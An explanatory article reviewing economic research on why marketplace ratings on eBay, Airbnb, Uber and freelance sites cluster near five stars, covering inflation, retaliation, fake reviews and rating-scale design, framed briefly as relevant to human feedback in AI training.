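# Star-rating inflation on Uber, Airbnb and eBay, and what it says about human feedback for AI

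## How high are ratings on eBay, Airbnb and Uber, and why are they so high?

Online marketplaces connect buyers and sellers who have never met, and almost all of them ask buyers to rate the seller afterwards. eBay buyers leave positive, neutral or negative ratings, while Airbnb guests and Uber riders give one to five stars. Marketplaces collect these ratings because buyers have to commit before they can see what they are getting. An Airbnb host knows whether a flat has been cleaned, but a guest booking from another city can't check and has to rely on past guests' ratings.

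The economist Steven Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, uses a small example to show why such a record can keep a market working. A buyer values an item at $25 and pays $15 in advance. Shipping costs the seller $5, so an honest sale leaves each side $10 better off, while a seller who keeps the money and ships nothing makes $15. A fraction p of sellers is honest, and the rest cheat whenever it earns them more. In a one-off sale the rest do cheat, so buying is worth the risk only if 10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, that is, if at least 60% of sellers are honest. If there is a second sale a month later, and a seller who cheats in the first sale loses it, cheating at once still brings $15, but shipping the first item and cheating on the second brings 10 + 15δ, where δ is the value today of a dollar next month. If δ is more than one third, even a dishonest seller ships the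 first item. The second buyer can be a different person, as long as she can see how the first sale went.

How well such scores work matters to AI researchers because they also rely on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer.

People who complain that ratings are "too high" may mean that the average is high, that scores are compressed, or that they are inflated. A high average alone doesn't make ratings uninformative, just as an exam that most pupils pass can still separate the best from the rest. Ceiling compression is the bunching of scores at or near the top of the scale, so that good and excellent get the same score. *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* (Decker) finds that such compression harms Airbnb's customers on average, even if they know exactly which qualities the five-star rating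 lumps together. Reputation inflation, a term used in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019), is a rise in ratings that occurs because raters lower their standards, without a matching rise in satisfaction. A marketplace can have compressed scores from its first day without any inflation, and scores can inflate from three stars to four without coming near the ceiling.

### What the scores look like

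eBay displays each seller's "percent positive", the number of positive ratings divided by the total of positive and negative ratings. The median seller has 100% and the tenth percentile is 98.21%, so a seller with 98 positive ratings and two negative ones ranks in the bottom tenth. Filippas and colleagues take these percentiles from a 2015 study by Chris Nosko and Tadelis, whose data cover close to two million sellers and more than fifteen million transactions between June 2011 and May 2014.

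Airbnb's ratings are also concentrated near the top. Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers found in 2015 that properties averaged 4.7 stars, with 94% at 4.5 or 5, according to Tadelis. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) gives the same finding as almost 95% of hosts. Ratings seem to have changed little since. In *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation*, Safari (2026) matched 216,248 listings in 34 US markets across snapshots from 2025 and 2026, and the typical listing still showed between 4.5 and 5 stars. Safari reports that Zervas and his co-authors also looked up the same properties on other sites and found that Airbnb's scores fell in a much narrower range. This suggests that the quality of the properties doesn't fully explain Airbnb's high scores, though the difference could also arise because the sites attract different guests.

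A commonly cited figure for Uber is that nearly 90% of trips on UberX, its main service, earned five stars in Chicago in early 2017. The figure comes from *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019), which also reports that riders rated just 29.8% of trips, compared with about 60% under an earlier version of the app that showed a rating screen after every ride. The 90% can only describe rated trips, so roughly a quarter of all trips received five stars.

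Both companies attach consequences to small differences within this narrow band. Many accounts give 4.6 as the average at which an Uber driver risks "deactivation", meaning removal from the app. They include the World Economic Forum's *Uber will start deactivating riders with low ratings* (2019), which also reports Uber's statement that the minimum can vary from city to city. In Chicago in 2017, according to Athey and colleagues, an average below 4.6 over both the last 50 and the last 500 trips brought only a first warning. A second warning came below 4.5 and a suspension below 4.4. A suspended driver could return after a quality course, but another spell below 4.4 led to permanent removal. A driver who got four stars, which means "good" on most scales, from every rider would have gone through every step. Airbnb rewards high averages with its Superhost badge, which requires at least 4.8.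 A host whose guests all give four or five stars loses the badge once more than one in five gives four.

### Silence, and how Nosko and Tadelis counted it

Many buyers who have a bad experience leave no score. Nosko and Tadelis found this in eBay's internal records, where complaints to customer service outnumbered negative scores three to one, so most of the problems did not show up in the public scores.

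They treated a buyer's silence as information and defined a new measure, "effective percent positive", as positive ratings divided by all of a seller's transactions, including those the buyer didn't rate. Suppose two sellers each have a hundred sales. One gets 80 positive ratings, one negative rating and no rating on the other 19 sales, while the other gets 50 positive ratings and no rating on the rest. The second seller scores higher on eBay's displayed measure, 100% to 98.8%, but the first scores higher on effective percent positive, 80% to 50%. Across eBay's real sellers, Tadelis reports, the new measure had a mean of 64% and a median of 67%, and scores varied far more than on the old one. Buyers could not calculate it because eBay did not display how many transactions a seller had completed.

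A satisfied buyer may leave no feedback simply because she is busy, so Nosko and Tadelis tested effective percent positive against buyers' later purchases. People who bought from a seller with a higher score were more likely to keep buying on eBay, which suggests they had a better experience. On its own, this is only a correlation, since committed eBay users might also be better at picking sellers.

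They therefore also reported a randomized experiment on the live site. For a random sample of buyers, eBay added the new measure to its search ranking, so that items from sellers who scored well on it appeared higher in the results. A control group searched without the change, and the experiment did not alter the displayed scores. Buyers in the treated group were significantly more likely to come back and purchase again. Because buyers were assigned at random, the difference must have come from the sellers they were steered towards. Sellers whose public scores were within a point or two of one another really did differ, and eBay already had the data to distinguish them. A 2019 study by Sonia Jaffe and colleagues took the same approach with Airbnb's data and found similar results.

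Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, makes the opposite assumption and treats a buyer's silence as approval. If the seller leaves positive feedback and the buyer leaves none, the system enters a positive on the buyer's behalf. An experiment on Airbnb, recounted by Tadelis, suggests that this assumption can be wrong. Andrey Fradkin and colleagues offered guests a coupon for leaving a review. The guests who reviewed because of the coupon, many of whom would probably have stayed silent without it, described worse experiences than reviewers in the control group.

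Uber is an exception. Athey and colleagues used data on speed, braking and acceleration from drivers' phones, and found that hard braking, slow stretches and long journey times lowered ratings and made riders slightly more likely to leave one. If unhappy riders are more likely to rate, missing ratings can't explain Uber's high scores, and the average might even rise a little if every rider left a rating.

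### Fear, favours and departures

Until 2008, eBay let sellers rate buyers as freely as buyers rated sellers. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied the timing of these paired ratings. In almost every pair, both ratings were positive or both were negative. In the vast majority of the negative pairs, the seller's rating came on the same day as the buyer's or the day after, while positive pairs were not so closely timed. Sellers were mostly retaliating, so buyers who wanted to keep a clean record had reason to avoid leaving negative ratings.

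In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving buyers anything but positive feedback. Saeedi observed that the overall quality of the marketplace improved as a result. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl followed about 15,000 eBay users from 2006 to 2009 and found that buyers' anonymous detailed ratings improved too. Buyers' fear of retaliation had evidently let some sellers make less effort. But that fear cannot be the main reason for eBay's high scores, because Nosko and Tadelis found a median score of 100% in data that begin three years after the rule changed. On Airbnb, where hosts and guests still review each other, an experiment that removed the chance to retaliate had a similar result. According to Tadelis's summary, retaliation and reward biased the reviews less than the lack of any incentive to leave honest ones.

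Goodwill raises scores as well. Fradkin and colleagues found that guests who had interacted socially with their hosts left fewer negative reviews. Money can have a similar effect. Luís Cabral and Lingfang Li found that a $1 rebate from the seller for leaving any rating cut eBay buyers' negative ratings by 22%. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, cites this result as a warning to platforms that encourage feedback. The Airbnb coupon had instead brought in more criticism. One likely reason is that the coupon came from the platform, whereas a seller's rebate, as Garg and Johari suggest, may make buyers feel obliged to be nice in return.

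Uber riders have another reason to rate generously, since they know a low score can threaten a driver's work. Quartz described a Lyft driver in California who posted a guide in his car to what each star rating meant. The entry for four stars began "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". Uber also began asking riders to explain any rating below five stars, which made five stars the rating that took the least effort.

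Ratings are high partly because bad sellers leave, as a reputation system is meant to ensure. Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that when an eBay seller receives a first negative rating, weekly sales growth drops from 5% to -8%. Stanford University's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025) reports that drivers Uber removed for low ratings drove measurably worse than average. But departures explain less than one might expect. Tadelis argues that they can't fully explain eBay's high ratings, because many complaints were about sellers who were still trading. Klein and his co-authors found that sellers left at the same rate before and after the 2008 reform.

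### Scores that sellers buy

Sellers can also fake a good record. Researchers have documented an organized market in fake reputations for sellers on Alibaba's platform in China. Fake reviews are hard to count because their writers try to imitate real customers. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier got around this by comparing reviews of the same hotels on travel sites that accept reviews from anyone and on sites that require a booking. Reviews on the open sites were more concentrated at the extremes, especially for hotels with local competitors. Athey and colleagues note that this includes the lowest ratings, so hotel owners seem to run down their neighbours as well as praise themselves. Fake reviews therefore account for some five-star ratings but don't necessarily raise the average of a whole market.

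Discounting is a legal way to do something similar. *Harvesting Ratings* models a new seller who knows whether their own quality is high or low. Buyers judge quality minus price, and they leave a rating only if their gain or loss exceeds the effort of rating. Suppose a product is worth $20 to a buyer who rates only when she gains or loses at least $5. She leaves no rating if she pays $18, but a positive one if she pays $8. Later customers see the rating but not the price she paid, so they can't tell whether the product was good or just cheap. The model implies that a low-quality seller may do well to sell cheaply at first and charge more once the ratings are in. It also implies that making ratings easier to leave, as Amazon did with one-click ratings, can produce more of them while making each less informative. The model covers only two sellers and two periods. Several empirical studies that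 the paper cites do find that lower prices raise ratings, but the model can't show how much of any platform's average comes from this.

### Perhaps the service is good

Ratings may also be high because most customers got what they wanted. A rider who arrives safely and on time may sincerely think the trip deserved five stars.

Uber offers the best evidence for this, because phone data measure driving without relying on anyone's opinion. In their 2019 draft, Athey and colleagues found UberX trips 0.16 standard deviations better than comparable trips in licensed taxis. The later journal version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, reports only that the two are comparable, even though UberX drivers, unlike Chicago's taxi drivers, had taken no two-week course or licensing exam. Drivers also improved after a single warning about their ratings, and kept up the improvement once they were no longer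 at risk, according to Stanford University. So ratings do affect quality, which may partly explain the high averages.

Another result in the same study hints at the opposite. Among drivers and riders with more than 20 trips, the identity of the driver accounted for about 36% of the variation in a driving-quality score built from the phone data, but for under 5% of the variation in stars. The identity of the rider accounted for 30% of the variation in stars. So drivers differ quite consistently, but their star ratings barely reflect this. This could be a sign of ceiling compression, but it could equally mean that riders don't much mind the differences, since the whole gap between UberX and taxis in the 2019 draft corresponded to less than a hundredth of a star.

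The scores alone cannot show which of these readings is right. As Filippas and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth for what the distribution of ratings in a market "should" look like at a given moment. If ninety out of a hundred rated trips got five stars, perhaps ninety were excellent and riders keep five stars for excellence. Or perhaps fifty were excellent, forty were passable, and riders give five stars to anything passable. Both cases produce the same scores, because a score depends on both the experience and the rater's standard. Scores from several years would show whether the distribution had moved, but a rise could still mean better service. To tell better service from lower standards, a researcher also needs a second measure of satisfaction for the same transactions, one less prone to inflation.

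## Why do ratings rise when satisfaction does not?

Filippas and colleagues had two such measures for a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer scores the freelancer from one to five on six qualities, including skill and communication, and the site combines the scores into a weighted average. Most employers also write a comment. Freelancers rate employers too, but neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed, so neither can retaliate for a bad rating by giving one. Over the site's history, 81.8% of employers who could leave feedback did so.

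The average score rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 by May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%, while scores of three or below, once common, almost disappeared. About 0.53 stars of the increase, nearly half, came in 2007.

Averages also rose in the four other marketplaces with available data: a rival freelance site, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out a durable asset, and a service that assigns each customer a nearby provider. Customers of the last one can't choose to return to a provider they like, so loyalty to good providers can't explain the rise there. On the main site, scores rose in much the same way for employers' first contracts, freelancers' first jobs, jobs under $100 and jobs over $1,000. A changing mix of users or jobs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but freelancers might still have become better at their work.

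### Separating better work from lower standards

Filippas and colleagues used the written comments as an alternative measure of satisfaction. They trained a statistical model on comments and scores from an early period to predict the score from the words, then applied it to later comments. The model predicts the score that an employer who wrote those words would have given under the old standards. If employers write more warmly because the work has improved, the predicted score rises too, and that part of the increase in actual scores counts as satisfaction. Any further increase counts as inflation.

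In the quarterly data for this test, the average score rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the score predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. Greater satisfaction therefore accounts for 0.29 of the 0.90-star increase, and inflation for the remaining 67.7%.

That share depends a good deal on how they estimate it. They trained the model behind it on 1,492 comments, all from the earliest quarter. When they trained it on 10,555 comments from a later period, the share fell to 56.6%. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier draft by Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), gave the share as "at least 35-45%". In the abstract of the 2022 *Marketing Science* version, Filippas and colleagues give no percentage and attribute "much of" the increase to inflation.

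They regard their estimates as lower bounds, because written praise may inflate as well. If work that once earned a "good" now earns a "great", the model's measure of satisfaction includes some of the inflation. Employers can exaggerate in writing, and one called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But written praise probably inflates more slowly than stars, because a freelancer can complain about a missing star more easily than about a lukewarm tone, and the site doesn't average comments or display them where employers first compare candidates.

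The method can also overstate inflation. It assumes that employers who write the same comment are equally satisfied, but fairly pleased and delighted employers might both write "good job". If freelancers improve, more of the employers who write it will be delighted and give five stars. The average score that goes with "good job" will then rise even though nobody has lowered their standards, and the method will count the rise as inflation. So the estimates are lower bounds only if this error is small.

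A simpler test compares identical sentences from 2008 and 2015, without any predictive model. The most common positive and negative sentences all came with higher scores in 2015. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The "good job" problem affects this test too, but "terrible" work probably did not improve by a whole star.

### What employers admitted in private

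The second alternative measure was private feedback. The site added a question to the end of its feedback form and told employers that neither freelancers nor other employers would see the answer. The question at first asked whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public over the same period.

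Of the employers who said privately that they would "definitely not" rehire a freelancer, 29.1% gave one star in public, but 28.4% gave four or more. Among those who answered "probably not", about a third gave a public score above 4.75. Almost no employers praised a freelancer in private while criticizing them in public. If employers had been careless or had misunderstood the question, they would probably have made mistakes in both directions.

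This shows that employers hold back criticism in public, but not that they do so more than they used to. To test whether they do, Filippas and colleagues followed both scores over time. In June 2014 the site replaced the rehiring question with one that asked employers how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private score fell, while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly. By the end, the percentage changes in the two scores since the start differed by 3.5 points. Employers seem to have become a little less satisfied but a little more generous in their public ratings. Nine months is a short period, but this result doesn't depend on interpreting written feedback.

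### Guilt or fear?

An employer might hide a bad opinion out of fear, since an angry freelancer can complain, criticize the employer elsewhere or refuse to help with the project later. Or the employer might not want to damage the freelancer's livelihood. Filippas and colleagues report that some employers gave each reason in the site's surveys.

A change in March 2015 helps to separate fear of retaliation from guilt about doing harm. The site announced that it would begin showing each freelancer's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so a freelancer usually couldn't tell who had given which. Freelancers could now lose work because of bad private scores, but they still had little opportunity to retaliate. Employers who feared only retaliation should therefore have kept scoring as before, while those who felt guilty should have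 become more generous.

Private scores began to rise at once. The change applied to everyone, so there was no control group, and scores could have risen because the new information helped employers hire better people. Filippas and colleagues therefore compared the private scores with predictions from employers' written comments, using a model trained before the change. The two had matched closely until then. Afterwards, the actual scores exceeded the predictions by an average of 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, and by a similar amount when the researchers compared each employer's scores only with that employer's earlier ones. In their preferred estimate, the gap was 0.067 points immediately after the change and grew by 0.011 points a month, reaching about 0.2 points after a year.

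That effect is small, but the average was already above nine and had little room to rise. In their 2019 draft, they projected that the average would reach the maximum about seven years after the change if it kept rising at the current rate. Public scores on the same site, however, had risen quickly at first and then levelled off.

The result points to guilt more than to fear of retaliation, but Filippas and colleagues raise another possibility. Once private scores mattered, freelancers had a reason to tell employers so and ask for a high score. An employer might then give a ten to get through an awkward conversation. In a survey described in the 2017 draft, 20% of the site's employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Anonymous batches don't prevent such pressure, because it comes before the employer rates anyone.

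The published article is more cautious about the cause of inflation than the drafts. In 2020 Filippas and colleagues wrote that they had identified the "root cause", but in the 2022 abstract they only "consider the likely causes". *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, is less cautious and attributes inflation to the pressure raters feel to leave "above average" ratings.

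### A model of the rater's choice

The 2020 draft includes a mathematical model based on reflected cost, the part of a bad rating's harm that the rater also feels, through guilt, complaints or fear of retaliation.

In the model, a fraction θ of freelancers are high-quality and the rest are low-quality. A high-quality freelancer does good work with probability qH, and a low-quality one with a lower probability, qL. Employers can't observe quality, only whether the freelancer's latest rating was good or bad, and they pay what they expect the work to be worth. A freelancer with a bad rating therefore earns less on the next job than one with a good rating. This difference is the wage penalty, Δw.

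An employer who receives good work has no reason to lie about it. After bad work, telling the truth gives the employer a benefit b, such as the satisfaction of being honest, but it also causes the freelancer a loss Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss. Some employers have a higher c than others. An employer tells the truth about bad work only if b is greater than cΔw, and otherwise gives a good rating.

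The size of the penalty depends on what other employers do. If p is the share of employers who report bad work truthfully, and k is the chance that a randomly chosen freelancer does bad work, then

Δw(p) = θ(1 − θ)(qH − qL)² / (k − pk²).

In this model, only bad work gets a bad rating, so a bad rating means the same thing no matter how many employers lie. A good rating may reflect either good work or bad work that the employer covered up. As more employers lie, good ratings become more common and less informative.

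Filippas and colleagues illustrate the model with qH = 0.8, qL = 0.2 and θ = 0.5, which makes k equal to 0.5. With those values it gives these results:

| Share of truthful employers (p) | Ratings that are good | Chance of high quality after a good rating | Chance of high quality after a bad rating | Wage penalty (Δw) | Information per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.28 bits |
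| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.09 bits |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 54% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.04 bits |

The last column uses the standard formula for mutual information, which measures how much a rating reduces uncertainty about quality on average. These figures are not in the draft. Half of all freelancers are of high quality, so one bit would settle whether a particular freelancer is. Even when every employer is honest, a single rating provides only 0.28 bits, because both kinds of freelancer do some good work and some bad. When three quarters of employers cover up bad work, about six sevenths of that information disappears, and an employer who sees a good rating knows little more than one who sees no rating.

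### Does a bad rating become costlier?

Reflected cost can explain why ratings are high, but not by itself why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues recognize this and argue that a given low score must also become more costly over time. Four stars was above the site's average in early 2007 and far below it in 2016, so a considerate employer had more reason to avoid giving four stars in 2016. As more employers avoid it, the average rises further and four stars looks even worse.

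The paper's formula implies the opposite. In the table, the wage penalty shrinks from 0.36 to 0.21 as lying spreads, because good ratings become less valuable and a freelancer loses less without one. Take an employer with b = 0.1 and c = 0.4. When everyone else is honest, this employer's loss from telling the truth about bad work is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, which exceeds the benefit of 0.1, so the employer lies. When only a quarter of employers are honest, the loss is about 0.08, and the same employer tells the truth. In this model, the spread of lying reduces the loss from honesty and so slows further inflation.

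Ratings still rise in the model, but only because Filippas and colleagues assume that every employer starts out honest. In each round, some employers who receive bad work find that they would be better off lying, until the share of honest employers stabilizes. Ratings therefore rise quickly and then level off, as they do in the data, even though the consequences of a low score never get worse.

An appendix to the draft changes two assumptions. Low-quality freelancers now sometimes do terrible work, with probability α, and employers always report it truthfully, though they may still cover up work that is merely bad. As more employers cover up bad work, a larger share of the bad ratings comes from terrible work, so a bad rating becomes stronger evidence of low quality. This result is closer to the argument about four stars.

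Even so, it doesn't guarantee that the penalty grows. The penalty is the gap between what freelancers earn after a good rating and after a bad one, and good ratings may be losing value at the same time. With the same numbers as before and α = 0.1, a freelancer with a bad rating has a 20% chance of being high quality when all employers are honest, 15% when a quarter are, and zero when none are. After a good rating, the chance falls from 80% to 57% and then to 53%. The gap between these chances determines the penalty, and it narrows from 60 percentage points to 41 before widening to 53. The penalty therefore grows only late in the process and never returns to its level when everyone was honest. The appendix also shows that good ratings can gain value as lying spreads, which makes the penalty grow throughout. This happens only if qL is greater than (1 − α)qH, so the two kinds of freelancer must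 do good work almost equally often and differ mainly in how often they do terrible work.

Part of the difficulty is that the model allows only good or bad ratings, while the argument is about a score in the middle of the scale whose meaning changes. A model with five possible scores might support the argument, but the draft doesn't include one. The evidence that standards fell and the evidence from March 2015 that employers rate more kindly when a score has consequences don't depend on the model. But the claim that each round of inflation makes the next more likely lacks support.

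### Beyond one marketplace

Ratings rose in all five marketplaces, but Filippas and colleagues could separate inflation from satisfaction in only one. *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, makes a similar comparison using more than five million reviews on the wine site Vivino from 2014 to 2020. Both expert and ordinary reviewers gave higher star ratings over time, but the opinions in their text changed little.

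This supports the finding that standards fall, but fits the explanation less well. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products, because a reviewer who gives a film or a bottle of wine a low score has little reason to feel guilty or fear a complaint. Some inflation on Vivino is compatible with that, but it suggests that something besides guilt and fear of complaints is raising ratings.

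Reviewers may also learn from one another what a normal score is. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of reviewers in an online platform community, found that newcomers are less likely to inflate their ratings. Some reviewers go through an "inflator" phase as they get used to the community, followed by a "veteran" phase. The study attributes this to reciprocity, the habit of returning favours. On the freelance site, though, even employers rating their first freelancer gave higher scores in later years than in earlier ones. They can't have learned this by rating on the site, but they may have picked it up from the scores displayed there or from other platforms.

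## How much information is lost, and can better design recover it?

Scores can rise without losing information. If every seller's average goes up by half a star, the best sellers still have the highest averages, and a reader who knows about the rise can subtract it. But a newcomer may not know about it, and may think 4.5 is a good score on a site where it is one of the lowest. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, suggest that platforms could help by showing each rating relative to other users' ratings.

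Subtracting the inflation from ratings stops working at the top of the scale. Suppose good sellers average 4.4 and excellent ones 4.9, and raters then become half a star more generous. Good sellers now show 4.9, but excellent ones can only rise to 5.0. After another small rise, both groups show 5.0, and no correction can separate them. According to Decker, more than 71% of Airbnb listings in the United States displayed five stars in 2019.

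### When the top score earns a bonus

*Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models how a platform can cause this pooling by rewarding a perfect score, for instance with a badge or a higher search ranking. Sellers pay to raise their displayed scores, for example by buying fake reviews, and buyers know this and allow for it. Raters don't lower their standards in this model, so it isn't about reputation inflation in the strict sense.

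Each seller is of high or low quality and has an honest score, the one it would show without cheating. A higher honest score is better evidence of high quality. A seller weighs the cost of reaching a higher score against the extra demand from buyers who would think better of the seller and the bonus attached to that score. Buyers work out the share of high-quality sellers at each displayed score, which Nguyen calls the score's credibility.

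In Nguyen's numerical example, half of all sellers are high-quality and displayed scores run from 4.4 to 5.0. Without cheating, 20% of high-quality sellers and 4% of low-quality ones would show 5.0. A seller with an honest 4.9 needs one fake five-star review for every genuine review to reach a displayed 5.0, while a seller with an honest 4.4 needs eleven. Some sellers can get fake reviews more cheaply than others.

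| Bonus for showing 5.0 | Sellers showing 5.0 | High quality among those at 4.9 | High quality among those at 5.0 | Value of ratings to buyers (honest scores = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scores, no cheating | 12% | 81% | 83% | 100 |
| None | 16% | 68% | 79% | 63 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 53 |
| 16 | 93% | 81% | 53% | 11 |
| 40 | 99.5% | 81% | 50% | 1 |

The bonus is in the same units as the seller's profit. The last column is the average gain to buyers from seeing ratings before deciding whether to buy. Nguyen doesn't report this gain as a share of the honest value, but the shares can be calculated from the paper's numbers.

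With a bonus of 2, a seller at 4.9 is more likely to be good than a seller at 5.0, because some sellers from every lower score have moved up to 5.0. Many sellers have also left 4.9, but good and bad ones left at the same rate and few others paid to move up to it, so the mix at 4.9 is nearly what it would be if everyone were honest. Cheap fake reviews can't produce this reversal without a bonus. If 5.0 earned nothing extra and buyers trusted it no more than 4.9, nobody would pay to move up to it, and only honest sellers would be left there.

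With a bonus of 2, only about 3% of sellers show a 4.9, so the score is little help to buyers even though it is credible. As the bonus grows, a 4.9 remains informative but becomes very rare, while a 5.0 becomes barely better evidence than no score.

Nguyen proves that, beyond a certain size, a larger bonus makes ratings less useful for every decision a buyer might face. Above that size, sellers either keep their honest score or go straight to 5.0. Suppose 70% of sellers with an honest 4.7 keep it under one bonus and 40% under a larger one. Changing three in seven of the 4.7s left under the smaller bonus to 5.0 at random would turn the old scores into the new ones. Random changes can't add information, so buyers can't choose better with the new scores than with the old. In the example, the proof covers bonuses above about 14.8, and the losses at smaller bonuses are calculated.

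The argument assumes that sellers with the same honest score cheat at the same rate, whatever their quality. If bad sellers at 4.7 cheated more than good ones, staying at 4.7 would be a sign of quality. The model also holds quality fixed, so a bonus can't encourage better work, although Uber drivers did improve when their ratings put them at risk. Its numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the loss on any real platform. Nguyen cites a 2017 study by Maslowska, Malthouse and Bernritter in which shoppers could be most likely to buy at a rating below perfect, but warns that prices, placement or the number of reviews might explain that.

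Nguyen shows that a platform could prevent the reversal by tying extra exposure to a score's credibility instead of the score itself. This would require a separate measure of quality, such as audits or complaint records. The platform would also have to want buyers to see differences in quality. But in Decker's model, giving five stars to every adequate listing raises Airbnb's profits because customers become willing to consider more listings.

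### Removing the fear of retaliation

When eBay announced that sellers could no longer leave negative ratings for buyers, it said that sellers were retaliating eight times as often as buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, measured what happened after the change in May 2008, using a second set of ratings that eBay had introduced a year earlier. Buyers gave one to five stars for the item description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges, and eBay published only averages, so sellers couldn't tell who had rated them poorly. The reform didn't change how these ratings worked, so they were a reasonable gauge of whether service had changed.

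After the reform, the share of positive ratings for eBay users who were mainly sellers at first fell by about 0.7 percentage points, as buyers reported bad experiences more freely. Then service seems to have improved. The average detailed rating rose from 4.706 to 4.764, roughly the distance from the 40th to the 60th percentile of sellers. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.09 stars, and those above it gained 0.03. Inflation is unlikely to explain the rise, because these ratings had hardly risen in the year before the reform. Many of the buyers' earlier complaints were about poor communication, which a seller can fix easily.

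Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from sellers trying harder and how much from weak sellers losing business. Since departures had not increased, Klein and colleagues concluded that existing sellers tried harder. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49% to 77% of the marketplace's improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share. The findings may differ partly because Klein and colleagues followed individual sellers, which excluded any gain from buyers moving to better ones. But they also found that weak sellers received as many ratings as before, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of trade.

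Either way, the reform improved service more than it widened the spread of public scores. The average user's share of positive ratings over the preceding year rose from 98.95% in June 2007 to 99.48% in June 2009. Some of that rise was automatic, because the figure includes ratings that users received as buyers, which could no longer be negative.

Airbnb tried to stop hosts and guests from retaliating against critical reviews by changing when it published them. Before 2014 it published each review as soon as it was submitted, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*. In an experiment, it hid reviews until both sides had submitted one or until two weeks had passed since checkout. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018) found in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* that people then retaliated less and returned fewer favours. People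 also wrote more reviews, perhaps because they were curious to see what the other side had written.

Holtz and Fradkin report that hiding reviews made guests 12% more likely to write something negative and hosts 17% more likely. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, presumably because some of them had been revenge. But the average guest rating fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star, so the crowding at five stars barely changed. Hiding reviews doesn't reduce a rater's guilt about giving a low score, and scores still inflated on the freelance site that Filippas and colleagues studied, which hides reviews in much the same way.

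The more candid reviews also didn't visibly help Airbnb's customers. In Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin writes that even large samples showed no effect on market outcomes. He also reports that the reviews Airbnb obtained with coupons were more negative than others but less closely related to the quality of the listing. Harsher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since a guest who picked a score at random would also bring down the average.

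### Changing what the top score means

Neither rule changes the convention that five stars means "fine". Garg and Johari tested whether different wording could change it, using the same freelance site. For 90 days in summer 2018, the site added an optional private question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions. One group rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Another answered the same question by choosing from "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!" Others compared the freelancer with their expectations, or with people they had hired before, where the top answer was "Best Freelancer I've Hired".

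Clients gave the top score in 80.6% of numerical answers, but in at most 35.8% of answers on any verbal scale. The top verbal answers also predicted rehiring better. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" were 1.56 times as likely as the average client to hire that person again during the test, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numerical five. Garg and Johari attribute the difference to people's dislike of feeling dishonest. Clients can give five stars for mediocre work without feeling like liars, because everyone does, but calling a mediocre freelancer the best they've hired would be a lie.

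One group also saw a note that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score. Its average was 3.78, compared with 3.76 for the group that saw the same question without the note. The wording of the question evidently mattered far more than the note. But the answers were private in every group, so we can't tell from this test how clients would behave if "Best Freelancer I've Hired" appeared on public profiles and freelancers started asking for it.

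Average answers on the verbal scales did not visibly rise over the 90 days, whereas the average on the numerical scale the site introduced in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in its first three months. The verbal scales may still inflate slowly, because clients who gave at least ten ratings gave higher scores over time, by an estimated full point after a hundred ratings. Garg and Johari expect a steady supply of new clients to hold the average down.

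BlaBlaCar, a French service where drivers offer seats on long journeys, provides a longer record with public ratings. Lambin and Palikot describe two redesigns of its rating system in *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026). Until February 2014, the site asked only whether users would travel with the person again. It then adopted five stars, each with a label. In 2016 it changed the top label from "Extraordinaire" to "Parfait" (perfect) and the second from "Excellent" to "Très bien" (very good). Average scores changed sharply with each redesign, while the tone of written reviews barely changed. The 2016 labels raised scores, probably because it is easier to call an uneventful ride perfect than extraordinary.

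Ratings seem to have become more informative after BlaBlaCar made its top label less demanding. Lambin and Palikot checked how well a single rating predicted the tone of a driver's next ten reviews. It explained 0.5% of the variation under the yes/no question, 2.1% under the first five-star scale and 3.7% after the relabelling. The percentages are small partly because one rating and the tone of a few comments are both noisy measures. Under the first five-star scale, about 93% of ratings had gone to the top two labels, and passengers may have struggled to tell those labels apart. There was no control group, and the site changed in other ways over those years, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The average score is a poor test of a redesign, because BlaBlaCar's average rose as its ratings became more informative, while Airbnb's coupons produced lower ratings that were less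 informative.

### Getting more out of existing reviews

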